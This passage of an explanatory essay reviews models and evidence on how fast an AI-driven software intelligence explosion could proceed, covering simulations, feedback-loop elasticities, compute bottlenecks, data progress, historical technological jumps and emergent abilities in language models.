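Ord's paper shows which kinds of growth are possible but doesn't estimate how fast progress would be. Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They count every source of AI progress except more compute as "software", including better data and training methods. Their simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's compute then stays fixed, and people never pause the work to check for safety or legal problems.

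They ran the simulation many times, drawing values at random for three main parameters:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes when the AIs take over. It ranges from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- The return to research ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think it is about 60% likely that progress will keep accelerating at first after the initial speed-up.
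- The distance to the limits of software ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten. At the recent rate of about a factor of ten a year, this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

They use a version of Jones's equation in which research needs both AI labour and experimental compute. In their median case, doubling the labour while compute stays fixed makes the combined research input only about 1.4 times as large. The return to research is 1.2 in this case, but the growth exponent is only 1.05, so each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last. This acceleration is brief because they assume that the return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. The return drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits, and progress then begins to slow.

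In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. In 41% of the runs, at least three years of progress happened within four months, and in 12% at least ten years did. Three years is about the time it took to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm, because that would require about 30 orders of magnitude of further improvement, far more than they think is available.

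The one-year figures depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. If software progress stayed at its new speed for a year, their range for the initial speed-up would give about a 60% chance of three years' progress and a 17% chance of ten, almost the same as in the simulation. Feedback matters much more for the shortest explosions. Without it, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be about 21% instead of 41%, and ten years' progress in four months would be impossible.

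A lot depends on the estimate of the initial speed-up, and the evidence for it is thin. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that overall progress would become between 2 and 20 times as fast, and their average guess implies about 10 times for software. Their estimates for separate sources of speed-up implied 28 times. Davidson and Houlden's own equation gives 15 times. They chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AIs might have found the easy improvements before full automation.

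The distance to the limits is even more uncertain. They assume that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, this leaves between two and six factors of ten before AI learns as efficiently as people. They then add four to ten more factors of ten for ways to beat human learning, such as better teaching material and brains without biological constraints. No one has observed gains of this size. The largest comparable gain they cite is a 100-fold reduction, over three years, in the training needed to match GPT-2.

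They also tested a version in which the company has to retrain its AI from scratch, which partly answers Ord's concern about generation time. Whenever software progress doubles in speed, the AIs use some of their efficiency gains to halve the length of training runs. This hardly changed the results. In another version, AI took over research gradually, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because this version started with a higher return to research and more room for improvement. The simulation gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. Davidson and Houlden call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

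### Feedback through the whole economy

That simulation covers only software, but better AI could also improve chips and help pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, models an "innovation network" in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better algorithms provide more AI researchers, who design better chips, which can run still more researchers. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

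In an ordinary economy, investment alone can't make growth explosive. A company can buy more machines, but each extra machine adds less output if the number of workers stays the same. AI lets companies buy something that does the workers' tasks. The summary *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states that growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately brings back more than a dollar of output.

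In their model, whether this happens depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using historical estimates for the first two, they find that AI would need to do only 13% of tasks for this to happen, if the share were the same in every sector. At 8%, AI would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much as automating one in producing ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much more slowly in chip research than in other sectors.

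The 13% figure depends on a strong assumption about how tasks combine. In the model's Cobb-Douglas formula, total output is the product of the outputs of different tasks, each raised to a fixed power, so a huge amount of one can always make up for too little of another. If AI does 13% of equally important tasks and its output on them rises a thousandfold, total output rises by a factor of 1000^0.13, or about 2.5, and would keep rising without limit as AI's output on those tasks grew. Under Amdahl's law, with the other 87% of the work still taking as long as before, output could never rise by more than about 15%.

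Davidson and colleagues think real bottlenecks are important. If AI labour becomes extremely plentiful, adding more may bring diminishing returns, an effect that the economists Jones and Tonetti have also modelled. But Davidson and colleagues argue that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The speed of automation is therefore as important as the share of tasks automated so far, and the 13% threshold doesn't specify how fast automation needs to be.

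Crossing the threshold also wouldn't make growth explode right away. Just above it, output might take many decades to approach infinity, so ordinary economic growth today is weak evidence about whether the economy has crossed it. In the paper's simulation of a faster case, AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and the singularity comes within six years. That simulation also leaves out the bottlenecks. The paper describes its finding as "a statement about possibility".

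### What the models cannot show

Small errors in the exponent can decide whether a model predicts an explosion. In the earlier example, where the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 11.6 months if r = 1.05 and about 12.4 if r = 0.95. After two years, the two paths are less than a month apart, a gap far too small for today's rough measures of AI progress to detect. But the path with r = 1.05 reaches infinity after about 29 years, while the path with r = 0.95 never does.

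Better measurements wouldn't completely solve this problem, because whether growth is singular depends on the return to research at every future level of A, and that return could later rise or fall. Ord gives the example of a score that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the score would grow about 310-fold in a year but never reach infinity. He still counts a return above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Power-law models also need an extra assumption to produce a ceiling, because diminishing returns in these models can slow growth but never stop it.

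It is also unclear how progress in A translates into ability. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points whenever a player's odds of winning multiply by a fixed factor, so the same progress can be linear in rating points and exponential in odds. There is no agreed scale for AI in general. A more serious problem is that efficiency could become unlimited without AI surpassing people at everything, since more computing might do little for work that a computer can't check. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a similar point about METR's time horizons. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, but the AI might still learn more slowly than a person or be less creative.

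Another common assumption is that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a hundred or a trillion of them. Jones's λ allows for some duplication of work but keeps that factor constant. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by the research group Epoch AI. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, often several times in a row. AI researchers also have to wait for training runs and avoid repeating one another's work.

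Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or AIs can use at once, and lets better technology raise it. If the limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard results still hold. If it rises more slowly, but faster than AI technology improves, an explosion still happens, but a slower one. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely. Easy copying might give AIs a big advantage here at first, but this could be a one-time gain.

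This makes a low return to research more informative than a high one. Trammell's model also has no explosion if algorithms have historically improved more slowly than the research effort behind them has grown. If they have improved faster, an explosion still depends on how quickly the limit rises, which hardly anyone has studied. He suggests giving the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents to find the size at which extra agents stop helping.

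## Estimates of how strong the feedback is and what could limit it

Trammell's test would measure only how well AI researchers work in large groups. In September 2026, Cunningham and other economists at the Elasticity Institute tried to estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop from existing data. In this loop, better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The economists describe these links with elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

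In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × e × c > 1

Here e is the elasticity of research effort to AI capability, and c is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the return to research is 1, c is 2 and e is 0.4. A 1% gain in efficiency makes models 2% more capable, which raises research effort by 0.8% and eventually raises efficiency by another 0.8%. Each round is smaller than the last, so the loop can't keep accelerating by itself. If e were 0.6, each round would be larger.

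### The 15% threshold

The economists estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency in pretraining has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips. Efficiency has therefore doubled once for each doubling of staff and chips, which gives a return of 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Across past models, doubling the training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises it by the same amount, which makes c about 6.5 in their units.

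Nobody has measured e, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 × 6.5 × e > 1, so e > 0.15

Each extra ECI point must therefore make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research that much more productive.

To compare this roughly with reality, they start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds enough capability to make research effort about 1.5 times as large, but self-sustaining acceleration would require research effort to double.

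The true figure may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. Research also needs chips, so making people four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive.

But the threshold may also be lower than 15%. The figure of threefold yearly progress comes from a 2024 study that covered only pretraining. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who put progress across the whole training process at tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%. The fourfold uplift would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. So the paper's conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on the yearly rate of progress, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of three.

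### Why the loop is probably getting stronger

Cunningham and colleagues expect e to rise. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the earliest models were almost useless for research. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. Suppose the first 12 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last four raised this to four times. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by about 28%, far above the threshold.

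Spending on AI labour offers another way to estimate e. Companies can get more AI research done by running more copies of a model or by using a better model. Older estimates of this trade-off imply that one extra ECI point helps as much as running 16 to 35% more copies. How much this helps research as a whole depends on how important AI labour is, which the economists measure by its share of research spending. By this method, e reaches 0.15 only if inference compute makes up at least half of research spending. At the low end of the estimates, e falls just short of 0.15 even if that share is 100%.

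No company publishes that share, but it is rising quickly at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, presumably because its researchers found the AI worth the compute. But if research effort grows faster and algorithmic progress doesn't, the return to research falls. For example, if running AI for coding accounted for 5% of research spending, research effort would have roughly doubled in those six months. Algorithmic efficiency would have grown 1.7-fold at its old pace, so the return would be only about 0.7.

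Returns to extra spending on AI labour can also fall quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The returns on human labour fell much more slowly. This supports what two of METR's researchers call the apple-picking model, in which AI quickly finds the easy improvements and then struggles with the rest. A better model might find harder improvements, so the experiment is stronger evidence about running today's AI for longer than about the next generation.

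### Why a narrow acceleration is more likely

Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, than across most of the economy, because the loop requires only AI that is good at improving AI.

Their main reason is that narrow tasks are easier to check. A computer can measure within minutes whether a change makes a program faster. Finding out whether a new network design will make a large model better at unfamiliar work takes far more time and money. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. More training might therefore be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, but not at work that is harder to measure, where good data are scarce.

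Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one stage a thousand times as efficient but can't improve the other. Total compute falls by only about half, so overall efficiency roughly doubles. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better engineering can make the program at most twice as fast.

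A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one. AI optimizing benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while people use them, which would help with almost any task. The economists consider this possible, but their model doesn't estimate how likely it is. Mathematics and software could therefore see extraordinary progress for some time before medicine or politics did.

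### Why other estimates disagree

Eighteen months earlier, Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reached a more favourable estimate of the return to research. They reviewed how quickly software had become more efficient in several areas:

| Area | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems | 16 months |
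| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training language models | about 8 months |
| Running language models, by cost | about 3.6 months |

They gave most weight to language models. The figure for training them is probably too slow, because it omits improvements made after pretraining. The figure for running them is probably too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on six months for both. They then compared this with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster, which means a return above 1.

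The estimated return on research effort depends on how fast that effort grows. If efficiency doubles every six months, the return is 2 if effort doubles every year and about 1.26 if effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

More important, the two papers cover different stages of automation. Eth and Davidson consider the stage when AI does all the research. Doubling efficiency then provides twice as many AI researchers, so e × c equals 1 and only the return to research matters. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI that still works alongside people, where e × c is about 0.56. With a return of 1.26, the loop would be too weak today but strong enough after full automation, so both papers could be right.

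Counting only researchers also leaves out compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, included both, using growth rates for an AI lab. Research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the return is about 0.96. But in an explosion with fixed compute, only labour grows. Since labour accounts for a third of research effort, the effective return falls to about 0.32, far too low for acceleration.

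The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about the present. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) used the Elasticity Institute's model and concluded that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, but the institute's own figures of 9% and 15% differ by less than a factor of two.

More cautious assumptions about uplift produce a gap as large as Naam's. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making researchers four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is about 3% per point, which is five times too little. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the loop is almost 11 times too weak. Using Ho's estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress would roughly halve both gaps.

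These calculations make it fairly likely that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself in the period the data cover, but they don't show that it will stay too weak. Naam expects AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. A loop that is five times too weak could strengthen quickly if AI took over the parts of research that still depend on people.

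### Can more researchers replace chips?

Economists often describe the limit that a shortage of chips puts on research with a production function called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". It gives the output from two inputs that can partly replace each other:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research effort, L is labour, K is experimental compute, and a is the weight on labour. The number ρ determines how well labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and research effort has no ceiling. When ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort.

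Take ρ = −0.2, equal weights, and labour and compute that both start at 1. If compute stays at 1, the formula becomes

Y = [0.5 × L^(−0.2) + 0.5]^(−5)

As the number of researchers grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero. Research effort therefore approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its starting level, and can never exceed it. The ceiling depends strongly on ρ:

| Number of researchers | Effort at ρ = 0 | Effort at ρ = −0.2 | Effort at ρ = −1 |
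|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 32 times | 10 times | 2 times |
| 1 million times as many | 1,000 times | 24 times | 2 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 times | 2 times |

The weights matter too. At ρ = −0.2, giving compute two-thirds of the weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 7.6.

A 32-fold ceiling on research effort would still allow a very fast takeoff, since researchers could do decades' worth of today's work in a year. But the ceiling would be hard to reach: Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins with 900 times as much research labour, which at ρ = −0.2 increases research effort only about tenfold. Each further doubling of labour adds less, so feedback that was strong at first could weaken long before research effort reached the ceiling.

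Davidson replies, in his paper with Eth, that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. In the CES formula, doubling both labour and the number of experiments doubles research effort, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling would then rise from 32 to 64 with the first doubling of efficiency, and to 128 with the second.

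This is a good reply if small experiments are informative enough, but it gets weaker the closer experiments have to be to the scale of the best models. Suppose a lab learns to train last year's model with a tenth of the compute. It can now run ten times as many experiments on models of that quality. But if it uses the savings to train a better model with the same compute as before, and has to test new ideas at that scale, it can't run any more experiments than last year.

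### What the labs' own growth shows

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well compute and labour can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the labs responded to changing prices. If a lab buys many more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper, chips can probably do some of the work that extra researchers would have done. If it keeps nearly the same mix, it probably needs both.

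The estimate depended on how research compute was measured. When all of it counted equally, compute and labour looked like good substitutes, which would mean no ceiling. When the measure was instead how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of the best models, they looked like complements, which would mean a low ceiling.

The results differ because the best models kept getting bigger. If a lab's research compute and its largest model's training compute both grow 100-fold, the lab can still run only as many full-scale experiments as before. The data can't show whether research compute or the number of full-scale experiments is the right measure, and four labs over a decade are a small sample. Both versions also extrapolate from human researchers, whose numbers never grew a thousandfold while compute stayed fixed.

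METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled offers more recent but indirect evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers to cause this:

1. Some progress comes from greater training compute, so algorithms alone must improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Research also needs experimental compute. If labour and compute matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas formula, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
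3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour uplift needed today may be around tenfold.

The estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put the uplift at about 12-fold, but it depends on METR's starting figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. With a starting figure of 1.4, the same reasoning, before its last step, requires only about a threefold uplift. Using ρ = −0.2 instead of Cobb-Douglas changes the answer much less, from 4–9 to about 4.5–12, because such a modest speed-up is far below the ceiling.

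Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, about 80% of which it tentatively attributed to AI. But experimental compute is a separate input from training compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has a strong incentive to buy them more experimental compute.

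He uses a formula in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute both quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone would make it only about 2.1 times as fast. Counting the extra compute separately, he estimates that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the company hasn't published how much experimental compute it uses. If he is right, a feedback loop that looks strong while a company keeps buying chips could be much weaker once the company stops buying them.

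According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. Even if METR is right, a year in which Anthropic keeps adding chips wouldn't show what would happen with a fixed supply.

### Improvements that need large models

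Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) that the share of compute a new method saves can depend on the size of the model. Most of these estimates assume that the share is the same at any size, so a method that halves the compute needed for a large model would also halve it for a small one.

An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time to see how much each contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

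They then trained models of different sizes and traced much of the missing gain to one design change. Around 2017, researchers began replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time, with transformers, which can process a whole passage in parallel. The transformer's advantage grew with training compute. Extrapolating to the largest models, the team could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. They estimated that pretraining efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones.

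Some past progress may have come from algorithms that helped only because companies kept building larger computers. That possibility weakens the case for an intelligence explosion on fixed compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of the algorithms (A), whichever is smaller. If T is 10 and A is 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, while raising T to 100 with the old algorithms increases it to 10,000.

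Davidson's reply about cheaper experiments may also be weaker if a method's main advantage appears only in large models, because small experiments could miss it. Researchers can sometimes work around this by testing models of several small sizes and extrapolating, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but detecting a surprising change at larger scale would still require a large, expensive run.

The history of algorithms can't show how much progress is possible on fixed compute, because the leading companies have never had to work with a fixed supply. Their compute kept growing, so they looked for algorithms that used it well. If the supply were fixed, AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that work better in small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

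### Progress that comes from data

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025). Suppose two companies train identical networks with the same compute, but one removes spam from its text and adds thousands of carefully solved programming problems. Its model will score higher, and anyone who compares only compute and scores will mistake the improvement for better algorithms.

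The strength of the feedback loop depends partly on how companies get the data. Filtering internet text probably gives a one-time gain, because the text can only become so clean. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand. AI can write programming exercises, solve them and run the code to check the answers, and it could help design better environments for reinforcement learning. It can't as easily generate the results of a drug trial or twenty years of experience in managing people. A shortage of such data would hold back broad abilities more than the narrow ones that help AI research.

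Ho and colleagues gave a more optimistic account in 2024, arguing that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, data would become less of a bottleneck as algorithms improved. Both accounts can be partly true, but they have different implications for the return to research. If companies achieved past gains by paying experts to write more training examples, an estimate that leaves out this spending would overstate the return to research, because it would include progress that came from the data.

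### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill want to replace these indirect estimates with experiments. To separate the effects of data and algorithms, a lab could train an older model design on today's data and a new design on old data, then compare both with the originals. If the old design with new data did nearly as well as today's models, Millidge would be largely right.

They also suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets. This would avoid a problem in Whitfill and Wu's data, where successful labs may have bought more chips and hired more people for the same reasons. Scaling studies, which test the same method on models of increasing size, would show how often small experiments predict the results of large ones.

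Randomizing the budgets of human researchers is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

Small changes in labour would provide little evidence about the ceiling, though. With equal weights, doubling labour on fixed compute makes research effort 1.41 times as large at ρ = 0 and 1.40 times as large at ρ = −0.2. No manager could tell these apart, even though research effort has no ceiling at ρ = 0 and cannot exceed 32 times its starting level at ρ = −0.2. With a thousand times as much labour, research effort would be 32 times as large at ρ = 0 but only ten times as large at ρ = −0.2. No company could hire a thousand times as many people to test this, but it could run a thousand times as many AI agents on a small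 research problem while holding their compute for experiments fixed.

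## Sudden jumps in past technology, in language models and in mathematics

These estimates all extend smooth trends, so they can't predict a sudden jump. One new idea could suddenly make AI much better, even if the feedback loop were weak. Past technology gives a rough idea of how often such jumps happen and what causes them.

### Ten large jumps in technology

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. To measure the jumps, the researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential curve. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that were more than 100 years ahead of a clear earlier trend:

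| Event | What changed |
|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure: from 13 to 62.5 metres |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Heaviest ship: about five times the previous record |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Short message across the Atlantic: from over a week to hours |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same again, after the first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Highest altitude of a projectile: from about 1 mile to 25 |
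| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing: about four times that of the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span: nearly doubled |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to the same weight of TNT: from about 2 to 4,500 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York: from 14 hours to 24 minutes |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor: from about 30 to over 90 kelvin |

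Four of the ten jumps involved crossing the Atlantic. Each happened when a technology that had been improving elsewhere became able to cross an ocean. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop until 1919. By then they were so much faster than ships that AI Impacts (2015) puts the jump at 351 years of progress. Anyone following the speed and range of planes could have predicted it.

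The jump to nuclear weapons had a different cause. They used a new source of energy, and the United States spent a huge amount on them soon after physicists realised they were possible. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were extreme mainly because someone decided to build them that way. The ship lost money for years, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

The Atlantic crossings are probably the best comparison for AI, which might get steadily better at research for years and then suddenly become able to do it without people. The *Great Eastern* is a worse comparison, because AI companies already compete hard on the abilities that matter most. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

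The survey doesn't give a reliable base rate, though. AI Impacts included many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so large jumps are probably rarer in ordinary trends. The rate also depends on whether one counts by year or by data point. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large jump per year, or about 1% per decade. But 1.4% of new data points were large jumps. At that rate, 20 record-setting AI models, which companies can produce in a year or two, would have a 25% chance of including at least one large jump.

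Measuring jumps in years also makes them look rare in fast-moving fields. The first telegraph cable was worth 2,085 years of progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in technological progress*, because ships had been getting faster so slowly. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 100-year jump would multiply efficiency by more than 10⁴⁷, which is surely impossible. A three-year jump would multiply it by 27 and matter a great deal, but would be too small for AI Impacts to count.

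The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used to extend the earlier trend. Warships had been growing at an accelerating pace, and extending that curve shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years to 11 or 13. A forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate will therefore see fewer discontinuities than one who expects it to stay exponential.

Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, related materials raised the record temperature for superconductivity to about 125 kelvin by 1988. But progress sometimes stopped after a jump. The Egyptians built a 146.5-metre pyramid within about a century of Djoser's, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

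### Two earlier accelerations of the world economy

Economic growth has sped up enormously over human history. The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Each person has some chance of coming up with a useful idea, and everyone can use it. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas. If P is population and c is a constant, the simplest version of his model is

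dP/dt = cP²

This has the same form as the basic equation for AI improving AI, with a growth exponent of 2, so it also gives singular growth. Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that larger populations grew faster for most of that time. He also used a natural experiment, in which rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500 the larger regions had more advanced technology, as his model predicts.

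In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population. Their formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day, the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year, down from a peak of about 2% in the 1960s. The feedback had weakened because people had fewer children as they got richer, so more output no longer led to more people with ideas. AI could restore that link, since a company can spend its extra income on running more AI researchers. But the failed forecast is a reason for caution about extending such a curve, even one that fits thousands of years of history.

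Hanson, in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), divided the same history into eras of steady growth. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about every 900 years with farming, and about every 15 years with industry. Each change of era therefore made growth roughly 60 to 250 times as fast. A third change of that size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

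Two earlier changes give little basis for extrapolation, and the oldest figures are partly guesswork. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that premodern population data are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated steadily or in a few big steps. The record does show that a much faster era can follow centuries of stable growth, but it is less informative about timing. The Industrial Revolution took a century or more, which was short compared with the 900-year doublings before it but very long compared with a fast takeoff.

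### From amateur to champion in chess and Go

Chess programs took 30 years to go from amateur level to beating the world champion. Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments in 1967, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. That is slower than we would expect if the gap between an average person and the best expert were small compared with the whole range of possible minds, as the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. Progress was also so smooth that a program four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out in AI Impacts' data.

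Progress in computer chess also stayed smooth after computers had surpassed people. According to METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the chess engine Stockfish gained about 675 rating points on fixed hardware between 2013 and 2026, or about 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration.

Progress in Go took longer overall but ended more abruptly. A program first beat a human beginner in 1968, and by about 2012 the best programs played like strong amateurs. AlphaGo beat a European champion in October 2015, one of the world's best players in March 2016 and the top-ranked player in May 2017. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs, equivalent to a lead of more than 1,000 rating points.

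In 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go starting from random play and within three days was better than the AlphaGo of March 2016. So a single training run can cross the whole range of human skill in days, even when researchers take decades to find the right method. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, which most jobs don't allow.

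### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

Language models also seemed to make sudden gains as they got bigger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller ones wouldn't predict it. In one example, the arithmetic scores of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, stayed near zero across its smaller versions as training compute grew by several factors of ten, then rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters.

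Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. An exact-match score gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Suppose a problem has ten steps, one mistake ruins the answer, and the model gets each step right with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds about ten percentage points to p, the scores look like this:

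| Training compute | Accuracy per step | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 90.4% |

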